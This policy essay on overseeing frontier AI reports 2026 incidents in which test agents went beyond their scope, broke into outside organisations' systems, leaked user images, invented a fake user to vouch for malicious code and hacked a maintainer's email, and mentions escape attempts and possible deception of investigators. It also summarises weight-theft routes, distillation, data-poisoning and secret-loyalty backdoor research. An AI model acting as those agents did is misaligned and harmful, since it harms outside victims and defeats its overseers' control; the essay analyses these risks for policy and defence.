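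OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot".

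The news led Anthropic to check its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

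A month later, Anthropic was less reassuring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems alongside the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

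AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain what happened there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Christiano used an example from AISI's testing in his lectures. Field reports that, in this example, a Claude agent met resistance from a software project's maintainer, invented a second user to vouch for its malicious code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

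Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will collect thousands of incidents even if its models seldom misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies, but some had victims, including ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents had leaked online. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

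### From cheating on a test to taking over

These events are good evidence that training can produce behaviour that developers do not want and may not notice. They are weaker evidence that a model would seek lasting power. In the tests, the models were asked to break into computers and ran with reduced safeguards. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own in the cases it reported in July. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off that was due in large part to unusual test conditions.

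Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more pessimistic. Platformer quotes her judgement that the agents had covered more than 50% of the distance to a complete AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside the company and then draw in newer and more capable models. Her percentage isn't based on any scale, and nobody knows whether the second half would be as easy as the first. The mechanism is more persuasive than her estimate, because agents that were pursuing only a test score took control of a research cluster along the way. The argument predicts that systems with ordinary goals will seek that kind of access.

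In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of that estimate. Their best guess was that July's models did pose a low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The veto probably did little to soften the review, since Anthropic allowed this criticism.

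Safety that depends on models being weak will not last as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, this time from the automation of AI research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and Anthropic has since released newer ones.

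People in the industry are worried too. Platformer reports that Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote after the Hugging Face investigation that no lab had a robust solution to these problems. Other AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they had limited confidence that companies could prevent all problematic behaviour. But preventing every failure is a much higher standard than preventing a catastrophe, so someone who doubts that companies will meet it could still agree with METR that the risk from the July models was low.

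### From a real risk to a role for the state

Someone who accepts all this could still doubt that it calls for government action. Most victims of misuse are strangers to the developer, but an AI takeover would harm the company's executives as much as anyone else. On this view, the executives already have the best possible reason to be careful.

Competition weakens that reply. Suppose two companies are each about to build a system with an independent 10% chance of taking over. If both go ahead, the chance of a takeover is 19%. A company that stops alone gives up its business and still leaves the world with a 10% risk, so it may carry on even though both would prefer that both stopped. Many in the industry think they are in a similar position. Platformer reports that in July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked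 the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown. Some investors suspected the leading firms of wanting rules that would protect their lead. That suspicion is reasonable about any particular rule, but the coordination problem would remain.

A harder problem is that the argument assumes harm that crosses borders, but a state's laws bind only the developers within its reach, even though every state has an interest in the danger. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did, but Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. If Ernst is right, national rules would reduce only the risk from American companies. That is still worth something while those companies are ahead, but it would be worth much less if the work moved abroad.

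The kind of oversight needed also depends on the degree of failure one has in mind. Ordinary law may be enough for incidents like those of 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". The law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. But victims can sue only if they know what happened to them, and at least two of the organisations that Claude entered did not know. After a takeover, there might be no court to sue in. The case for rules that apply in advance therefore grows with the size of the harm one expects.

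Christiano's lectures suggest another reason for officials to inform themselves early. He said that if a government tried to shut down a rogue system, the system could recruit human allies and create confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the company or an abusive government. Officials who had never examined the system would have to rely on the company's account, and the company might be as confused as they were.

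### Oversight before good measurement

No regulator can yet measure misalignment, so nobody would know how to apply a law that required developers to prove a model was aligned before they used it. A model that recognises a test may pass it and behave differently afterwards. A model may also mislead the people investigating an incident. METR's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the incident, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. A certificate of alignment might do more harm than good if a company relied on it to give a model wider access.

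That objection is strong against any licence that depends on an alignment score, but weak against rules about a model's surroundings. Apollo Research thinks that governance based on what models can do and tend to do is not yet mature, and recommends limiting where companies use a system, which tools it has and what permissions they give it. An inspector can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet without knowing anything about the model's goals. Such a check would have caught the mistake behind the incidents Anthropic reported in July.

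Giving investigators access is useful even before good measurement exists, because it helps create the knowledge that measurement needs. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and Redwood Research in, but it limited their inquiry to 7 to 13 July, which excluded most of the period when agents attacked OpenAI's own networks, from 13 to 19 July. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those experts would need to run the models involved and study the training data.

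With incident reports, officials could learn how common such failures are without relying largely on what companies choose to publish, as they do now. A count of incidents alone would be misleading, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, and would appear more dangerous despite being more careful. A useful report therefore has to include how many runs the company searched and what situations the models faced in them. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Opus 5.5, reporting that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not otherwise solve.

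All of this assumes that smaller failures will come before a catastrophic one. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and added that "next time, we may not be so lucky". Governments can learn from any further warnings and tighten the rules as measurement improves. But if the next serious failure is irreversible, only limits already in force would help, and officials would have had to set them without a reliable measure of the danger.

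## The argument from theft

A developer can watch its agents, screen its customers and keep its test machines off the internet, but these precautions have no effect on a copy of the model that someone has stolen and is running elsewhere. The argument for oversight based on theft therefore does not depend on any wrongdoing by the developer, and an official who fully trusts the company's executives can still accept it.

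Even a careful company can have its model stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service, with more people, money and legal cover than any company's security team. A thief has no reason to keep the model's safeguards and can run it cheaply. RAND estimated that the computing needed to generate about 750 words cost less than half a cent. The company loses some business, but other people suffer the harm from whatever the thief does with the model.

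### How much protection a firm would buy

A developer whose model is stolen still has the model and can go on selling access to it, so it loses only the business that the theft drives away, plus some reputation. If a spy agency uses the stolen model in secret, the developer may lose no business at all. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company does not sell Claude in China, for national security reasons. It would therefore lose few Chinese customers if Chinese intelligence stole the model.

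In this invented example, a theft would cost a developer $3 billion and everyone else $30 billion, and the developer can choose among four standards of protection. The last two columns add the price of each standard to the expected loss, which is the chance of theft multiplied by the damage.

| Protection | Price | Chance of theft | Total for the firm | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $50 million | 20% | $650 million | $6.65 billion |
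| Strong | $150 million | 12% | $510 million | $4.11 billion |
| Very strong | $500 million | 5% | $650 million | $2.15 billion |
| Extreme | $1.5 billion | 1% | $1.53 billion | $1.83 billion |

The firm does best with strong protection, which costs three times as much as basic protection. The next step up costs another $350 million and lowers the firm's expected loss by only $210 million, so the firm stops there. Society has $33 billion at stake, so the same step lowers its expected loss by $2.31 billion, and even the extreme standard is worth the price to society.

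The result depends on two of the invented figures, the damage to others and the firm's own loss. If the damage to others were below $2 billion, strong protection would be best for society too, and a government would have nothing to correct. Only the arguments about misuse and loss of control give a reason to expect more damage than that. If a theft would cost the firm more than $25 billion, the firm would buy the extreme standard without being required to. A loss that large is conceivable for a company whose whole value rests on its models, but less likely if the thief is a state that wants to use the model quietly.

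### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Nobody knows how likely a real company is to have its model weights stolen, and estimating this means asking who might attack and how. RAND researchers asked 32 experts these questions, including 14 senior people at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine groups.

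Many of the routes are ordinary computer crime. An attacker exploits outdated software, tricks an employee into giving up a password, or finds a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Other routes go through a supplier's code, or through an employee who takes a bribe or gives in to blackmail. Some need physical access, but the equipment can be cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. The most extreme routes are an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND reports that attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real systems, though not necessarily to steal AI models.

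A thief may need only one of these many routes to work, so excellent software security does not make up for an engineer who will take a bribe. Eight of the routes are probably closed to criminals and insiders but open to capable states, and RAND suspects that many companies have not considered them. The experts scored how feasible each route was against an average technology company with basic protection, so their scores are a guide to what attackers can do but do not measure how exposed any particular AI developer is.

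### The five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a matching security level (SL) for each. The table gives the rough upper limit for each class, as restated in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of added protection |
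|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with access | Restricted software for handling weights, checks on insiders |
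| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a one in ten chance of failing, an attacker would get through two layers one time in a hundred and through four layers one time in 10,000. These figures hold only if the layers are independent; if one administrator held the keys to all four, they would protect no better than a single layer.

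The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights, which can take up terabytes. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware sends out at most one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy the model, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of the experts thought such limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience. Others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

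The experts disagreed little about SL1 and SL2, only about details of SL3, and fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

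Experts may disagree about the danger of state attacks partly because the best evidence is secret, and some of them have read only published reports. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community. One difficulty is that a company that serves customers online cannot keep every copy of its model offline. RAND wanted researchers to develop hardware that could run a model for customers without exposing the weights. The experts strongly agreed on one intermediate step, confidential computing,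 which protects data inside the chip during processing, but in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for this use.

A government could therefore rely on broad expert agreement if it asked companies to meet SL2, but demanding SL5 would mean asking for something that nobody had built and that some experts thought would not work.

### Research secrets

A developer's research secrets are harder to protect than its weights, which are files on known machines, because the secrets are spread across its code, documents, staff messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these secrets "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and know-how that make AI systems cheaper or more capable. They note that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who stole the latest techniques could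 save years of work.

RAND consulted 20 experts for this second report and counted 44 routes of attack. Six are specific to research secrets, including drawing a secret out of a researcher in conversation and reading it over someone's shoulder. Participants said that even some of the most important ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A limit on outgoing data that delays a thief by 23 days would not protect a secret that someone can explain in a minute.

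The main defence is to divide the secrets so that few people know many of them. At the second level, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, it creates formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people, and at the fourth it separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, researchers may not work remotely, and the company restricts their travel and may house them on site.

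These rules hinder research because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. The experts disagreed about whether the rules were justified. Those from intelligence mostly considered measures such as shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether they were necessary or worth the money. RAND takes no position on which discoveries a company should keep secret, since publishing some of them helps science.

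The value of a stolen secret depends on who steals it. Weights work once loaded onto suitable chips, so a criminal group with a modest budget could use them. A training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Such a group could do little with a method except sell it, but a state with its own AI industry might value it more than any single model, because it could apply the method to every model it trained afterwards. Guarding only the weights would therefore do much more to stop criminals than to stop a technologically advanced rival.

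### What companies promise

Companies have an obvious reason to guard models this valuable, and an opponent of oversight might conclude that the government doesn't need to tell them to. Many have also made public commitments. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which includes protecting models from theft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider cannot tell whether the company has kept them.

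These scores cover risk management as a whole, not just security, and they measure what companies have written down. A developer may protect its weights much better than its framework suggests, and has good reason not to publish the details. The scores are better evidence that outsiders cannot hold companies to their promises than that the companies are careless. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the think tank IAPS, Rosen and Covino go further, judging that most frontier companies' current security leaves them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

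The law adds little pressure so far. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. That fine is small compared with the cost of serious security. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are hard to violate.

The self-interest objection is correct that firms will spend a good deal on security. The firm in the example tripled its budget without outside pressure. But oversight is unnecessary only if a firm's own losses from theft would be large enough to make it buy as much security as the public needs, and that is doubtful when the likely thief is a secretive state.

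### Thefts and leaks so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case of weight theft, and none seems to have come to light since. However, RAND points to two irreversible leaks of leading models, Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, though it counts only one as beyond dispute. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that a model close to GPT-4's performance had leaked. In both cases someone with legitimate access seems to have passed on a copy, which fits the experts' view that insiders are a major risk.

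Thieves have had more success with information about models. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, an intruder reportedly got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology, but apparently not training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the breach from *The New York Times* the following year. Because companies can keep intrusions quiet, the public record of them is probably incomplete.

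More recent incidents have exposed weaknesses in developers' defences. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes a security test in September in which researchers from the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code. Two months earlier, OpenAI's own agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Neither incident was a theft of weights, but if a small security firm and a group of misbehaving test agents could get that far, a well-funded intelligence service might get further.

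These episodes also raise a question about RAND's classes of attacker, which measure capability mainly in people and money. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network for $168, well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur. The test conditions favoured the model, so the result does not show that amateurs can match states. But it suggests that a given sum now buys more attacking skill than it did in 2024, so a system built to SL3 then may no longer stop all the attackers it was meant to stop.

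The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, because they would probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or post the files online. It is much weaker evidence about states. RAND notes that most intrusions by sophisticated attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and an intelligence service with a copy of a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

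### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Researchers routinely do this with their own models, or with permission. Disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model against the terms of use.

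RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, but it differs from theft of weights in ways that matter for policy. The copier gets an imitation of some of the model's behaviour, which may be weaker than the original, and still needs chips and a model of its own to train. The copier also has access as a customer, so guards and isolated servers do not prevent distillation. But both distillation and theft can produce a model without safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic warned that distilled models would lack them and could help with weapons or cybercrime, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

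Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might look like an ordinary busy user. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

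The US government made similar accusations that month. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six companies: the three Anthropic had accused in February, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked them. The agencies also allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

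The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. This inconsistency casts doubt on the dates more than on the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic says it saw on its own service.

Distillation is good evidence that Chinese developers want what American models can do and will break rules to get it. It is poor evidence that they can steal weights. If anything, it counts slightly the other way, since a company that already had Claude's weights would hardly need thousands of fake accounts. (A spy agency might have them and not share them.)

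The remedies differ too. The three agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect copying, so that the data is worth less. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubts that Washington can do much more, because it lacks the leverage to change how the Chinese AI industry behaves. Fortified data centres address a different problem, so the distillation campaigns are not evidence that they are needed.

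### A lead of seven months

Another objection is that a rival gains little from theft because it is close behind anyway. Just Security puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and Rosen and Covino put the gap at seven to eight months. If China will have an equally good model by next summer, stealing one this winter only gives it that capability a few months earlier.

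But a few months can make a large difference. OpenAI's models went from never passing AISI's hardest test to passing it routinely within about five months. A state that stole the newest model could use those abilities against hospitals or power companies that expected several more months to prepare. It might also steal an unreleased model, and so gain more than a comparison of public models would suggest.

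The gap between American and Chinese AI might also be wider without copying. Just Security cites a Brookings Institution suggestion that distillation may help explain how Chinese labs come close to American performance with far less computing power. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Stolen weights would let a country with fewer chips skip the training run, though it would still need chips to use the model on a large scale.

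The objection does show that there is little point in spending heavily to guard a model once a rival has built one as good, or someone has released an equally capable open-weight model. The theft argument therefore supports strong protection for the newest models and the research behind the next ones, but much lighter protection a year later. Under this argument, the value of security also depends on how defenders use the extra time, since a seven-month delay is worth very little if nobody fixes anything during it.

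### Attackers that no company can stop

Most possible thieves are not leading states devoting a thousand people to a single target. Security spending can therefore still be worthwhile even if, as some of RAND's experts thought, no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year, but only a handful of the top-priority kind. A developer that reached SL4 would force such an attacker to use one of its few top-priority operations.

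A state might well decide that a frontier model was worth the effort of stealing. The more dangerous a model is, the more a state will want it, so security is least likely to prevent the theft of the models that most need protection. Security can still help by slowing a theft down or revealing it. A government that knows a rival has a copy of a model can warn the likely targets, speed up repairs and prepare for the right opponent.

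Even that might not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model. Someone convinced that a leading state can steal any model it wants has reason to ask whether a company should train such a model before anyone knows how to protect it. That leads to more government involvement than the theft argument first proposed, so the objection is awkward for opponents of oversight to rely on.

### What only a government can supply

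A company can improve its own security, but it cannot lawfully intercept a foreign spy agency's communications. If an intelligence service learns that attackers have compromised a supplier or are trying to recruit an engineer, a warning may protect the company more than another layer of encryption would. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments share such classified intelligence with AI companies, because threats from states "exceed what any single company can address alone". It also recommends vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

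The more than 20 leaders and specialists behind that agenda gave the highest importance to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Only a government can credibly threaten sanctions or retaliation. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could expand the firm's market. That warrants caution about the proposals for more testing and auditing, but it hardly affects the case for intelligence sharing or deterrence, which Irregular cannot sell.

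Rosen and Covino propose extending the US National Security Agency's existing partnership with industry, run through its AI Security Center, to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. Companies could volunteer for help in detecting and analysing threats. The White House would coordinate work by the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI on technical standards for high-security data centres, with research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware. A small pilot project would test whether a company can run a model for users under such protection, and at what cost. The pilot seems especially worthwhile because the experts disagree about the higher levels partly over costs that nobody has measured.

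Such voluntary help improves security and perhaps makes it cheaper, but a gap remains between the protection a firm will pay for and what the public needs. In the example, moving from strong to extreme protection would leave the firm $1.02 billion worse off, even after counting the theft losses it avoided. If the government paid the firm that amount, the public would still benefit overall, because its expected damage would fall by $3.3 billion. Gekker and colleagues support public investment in measures that firms cannot justify commercially. Alternatively, the government could require the protection and leave the firm and its customers to bear the cost. Firms would accept a subsidy more easily, but taxpayers would then be paying to guard a private firm's property, and the firm would have a reason to exaggerate the cost.

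Government help also brings a risk. The American intelligence agencies that would advise the companies are on RAND's list of organisations that have suffered severe breaches. If an agency kept its own copy of a model's weights, thieves could steal them from the agency as well as from the company. The agency could share warnings, vet staff and test a company's defences without holding a copy.

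## The argument from sabotage

A saboteur changes the developer's own model, which a theft leaves intact, and the developer may go on using and selling the altered version without knowing. The saboteur also does not need the chips and engineers that a thief needs to get much out of a stolen model, because the developer runs the altered model and its customers install it in banks, ministries and armies.

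### Degraded models and hidden behaviour

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS, describes two kinds of attack. An attacker can degrade a model so that it reasons less well or wastes computing power, or plant hidden behaviour in it so that it serves the attacker's interests. The report calls the first kind "sabotage" and the second "subversion", but both are sabotage in the ordinary sense.

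| Form | What the attacker achieves | How easily a developer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | The model becomes less capable or less efficient | Fairly easily, from falling test scores |
| Political slant | Answers lean towards a government or cause | Fairly easily, by asking many questions on sensitive topics |
| Simple trigger, or "backdoor" | The model misbehaves when it meets a certain phrase or setting | With difficulty, if testers never supply the trigger |
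| Secret loyalty | The model works for someone's interests and judges for itself how to do so | Perhaps hardly at all |

A developer has good commercial reasons to guard against degradation, because customers will leave a model that gets worse, but much less reason to guard against hidden behaviour. If a model wrote sound code for everyone except defence contractors, its test scores would hold up and the developer would keep most of its sales, while the contractors would bear the loss. The argument from external costs is therefore stronger for hidden behaviour than for degradation, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the market alone will pay for the defences.

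Their report opens with an imagined case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a coding model so that it puts subtle flaws into American software, and nobody notices for nine months. Banerjee himself thinks somebody would quite plausibly have caught the fault before release, because behaviour that appears across all American software would appear often enough for testers to see it. A simple but obscure trigger would be harder to detect, but it would affect only the few systems that contained it.

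A model with a secret loyalty might avoid that choice by working out when it was safe to act. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the awareness and independence to do this. They published in early 2026, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their judgement may already need revising.

### Keeping weights in and bad data out

The limits on outgoing data at RAND's higher security levels work because model weights are so large. Some people in AI safety argue that no similar limit can work on incoming data, because training a model requires enormous amounts of data from outside. If they are right, a developer could reach RAND's highest level and prevent any theft of its weights, but still have its model sabotaged.

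Sabotaging a model can require moving far less data than stealing one. In the largest published experiment on corrupting a model through its training text, the harmful documents totaled roughly two megabytes. The connection over which a thief would need 23 days to steal a model could carry those documents in two seconds.

A saboteur could also corrupt the system that monitors the main model, such as a second model that checks its work. If the main model is already misaligned, that alone might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers who have come to trust the model may have few controls around it, which would make tampering easier.

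But adding corrupted data to a model's training set is easier than making it have the intended effect. Someone who posts corrupted text on the public web cannot tell whether the developer will collect it, whether a filter will remove it, or whether later training will undo its effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". An attacker with access to the private data used in later stages of training is more likely to succeed, but usually needs an insider. Vetting and restricted access hinder disloyal insiders whether they mean to steal or to tamper, so measures against theft do least to prevent sabotage through public data. A rival state may also prefer copying a model to sabotaging it.

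### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to sabotage, because they are trained on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

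The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The planted fault was more serious in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The number of corrupted examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

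Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size, but Souly and colleagues tested only simple planted behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. They did not check whether these behaviours would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. They also note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Their result counts against the reassuring idea that a large volume of training data dilutes the poison, but it leaves open how hard it would be to corrupt a frontier model in practice.

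There is little evidence of such sabotage outside the laboratory. A Russian network of about 150 websites, known as Pravda, has published millions of articles in a form suited to the programs that collect text for AI, but Banerjee found no good evidence that they had changed how any model behaves. His best example of public text having such an effect involved Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who publishes prompts that defeat models' safeguards. So many of these prompts had entered the training data of xAI's Grok 4 that a short reference to Pliny could switch the safeguards off. Banerjee thought this was an accident, while his later report with Aarne describes a similar episode with a DeepSeek model as deliberate. Either way, text that one person posted publicly seems to have weakened the safeguards of commercial models, though outsiders soon noticed, which a spy agency would regard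 as a failure.

### Secret loyalties

Most of the catastrophic scenarios involve more than a trigger phrase. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to treat the threat as a problem of its own, because market pressure and public debate will not correct a loyalty designed to escape scrutiny.

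One of the two pieces of evidence offered for the sabotage argument is that Grok 4, a frontier model, looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company called the behaviour unintended. The case shows that a model sold to the public can favour one person without anyone announcing it, but not that anyone planted the preference.

The other is a proof of concept. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users to act on extreme views, even violently, if doing so would help this politician, and to behave normally otherwise. At each size, they gave this encouragement in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger the loyalty, and did the same for a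 different politician at most 1% of the time.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them, without examining their weights. Auditors found nothing with any of five techniques when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew which politician to ask about, the most successful technique was asking directly, which exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

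Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random samples and rated how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was corrupt, the monitor gave seven samples the top rating, and five of them were corrupt. When the share fell to one in 32, it gave three samples the top rating, and one was corrupt, which is enough to start an investigation. But one in 32 is almost 20,000 times the share of corrupted text in the training data of the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained. At that lower share, a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no corrupted text, so a developer would have to screen all the data.

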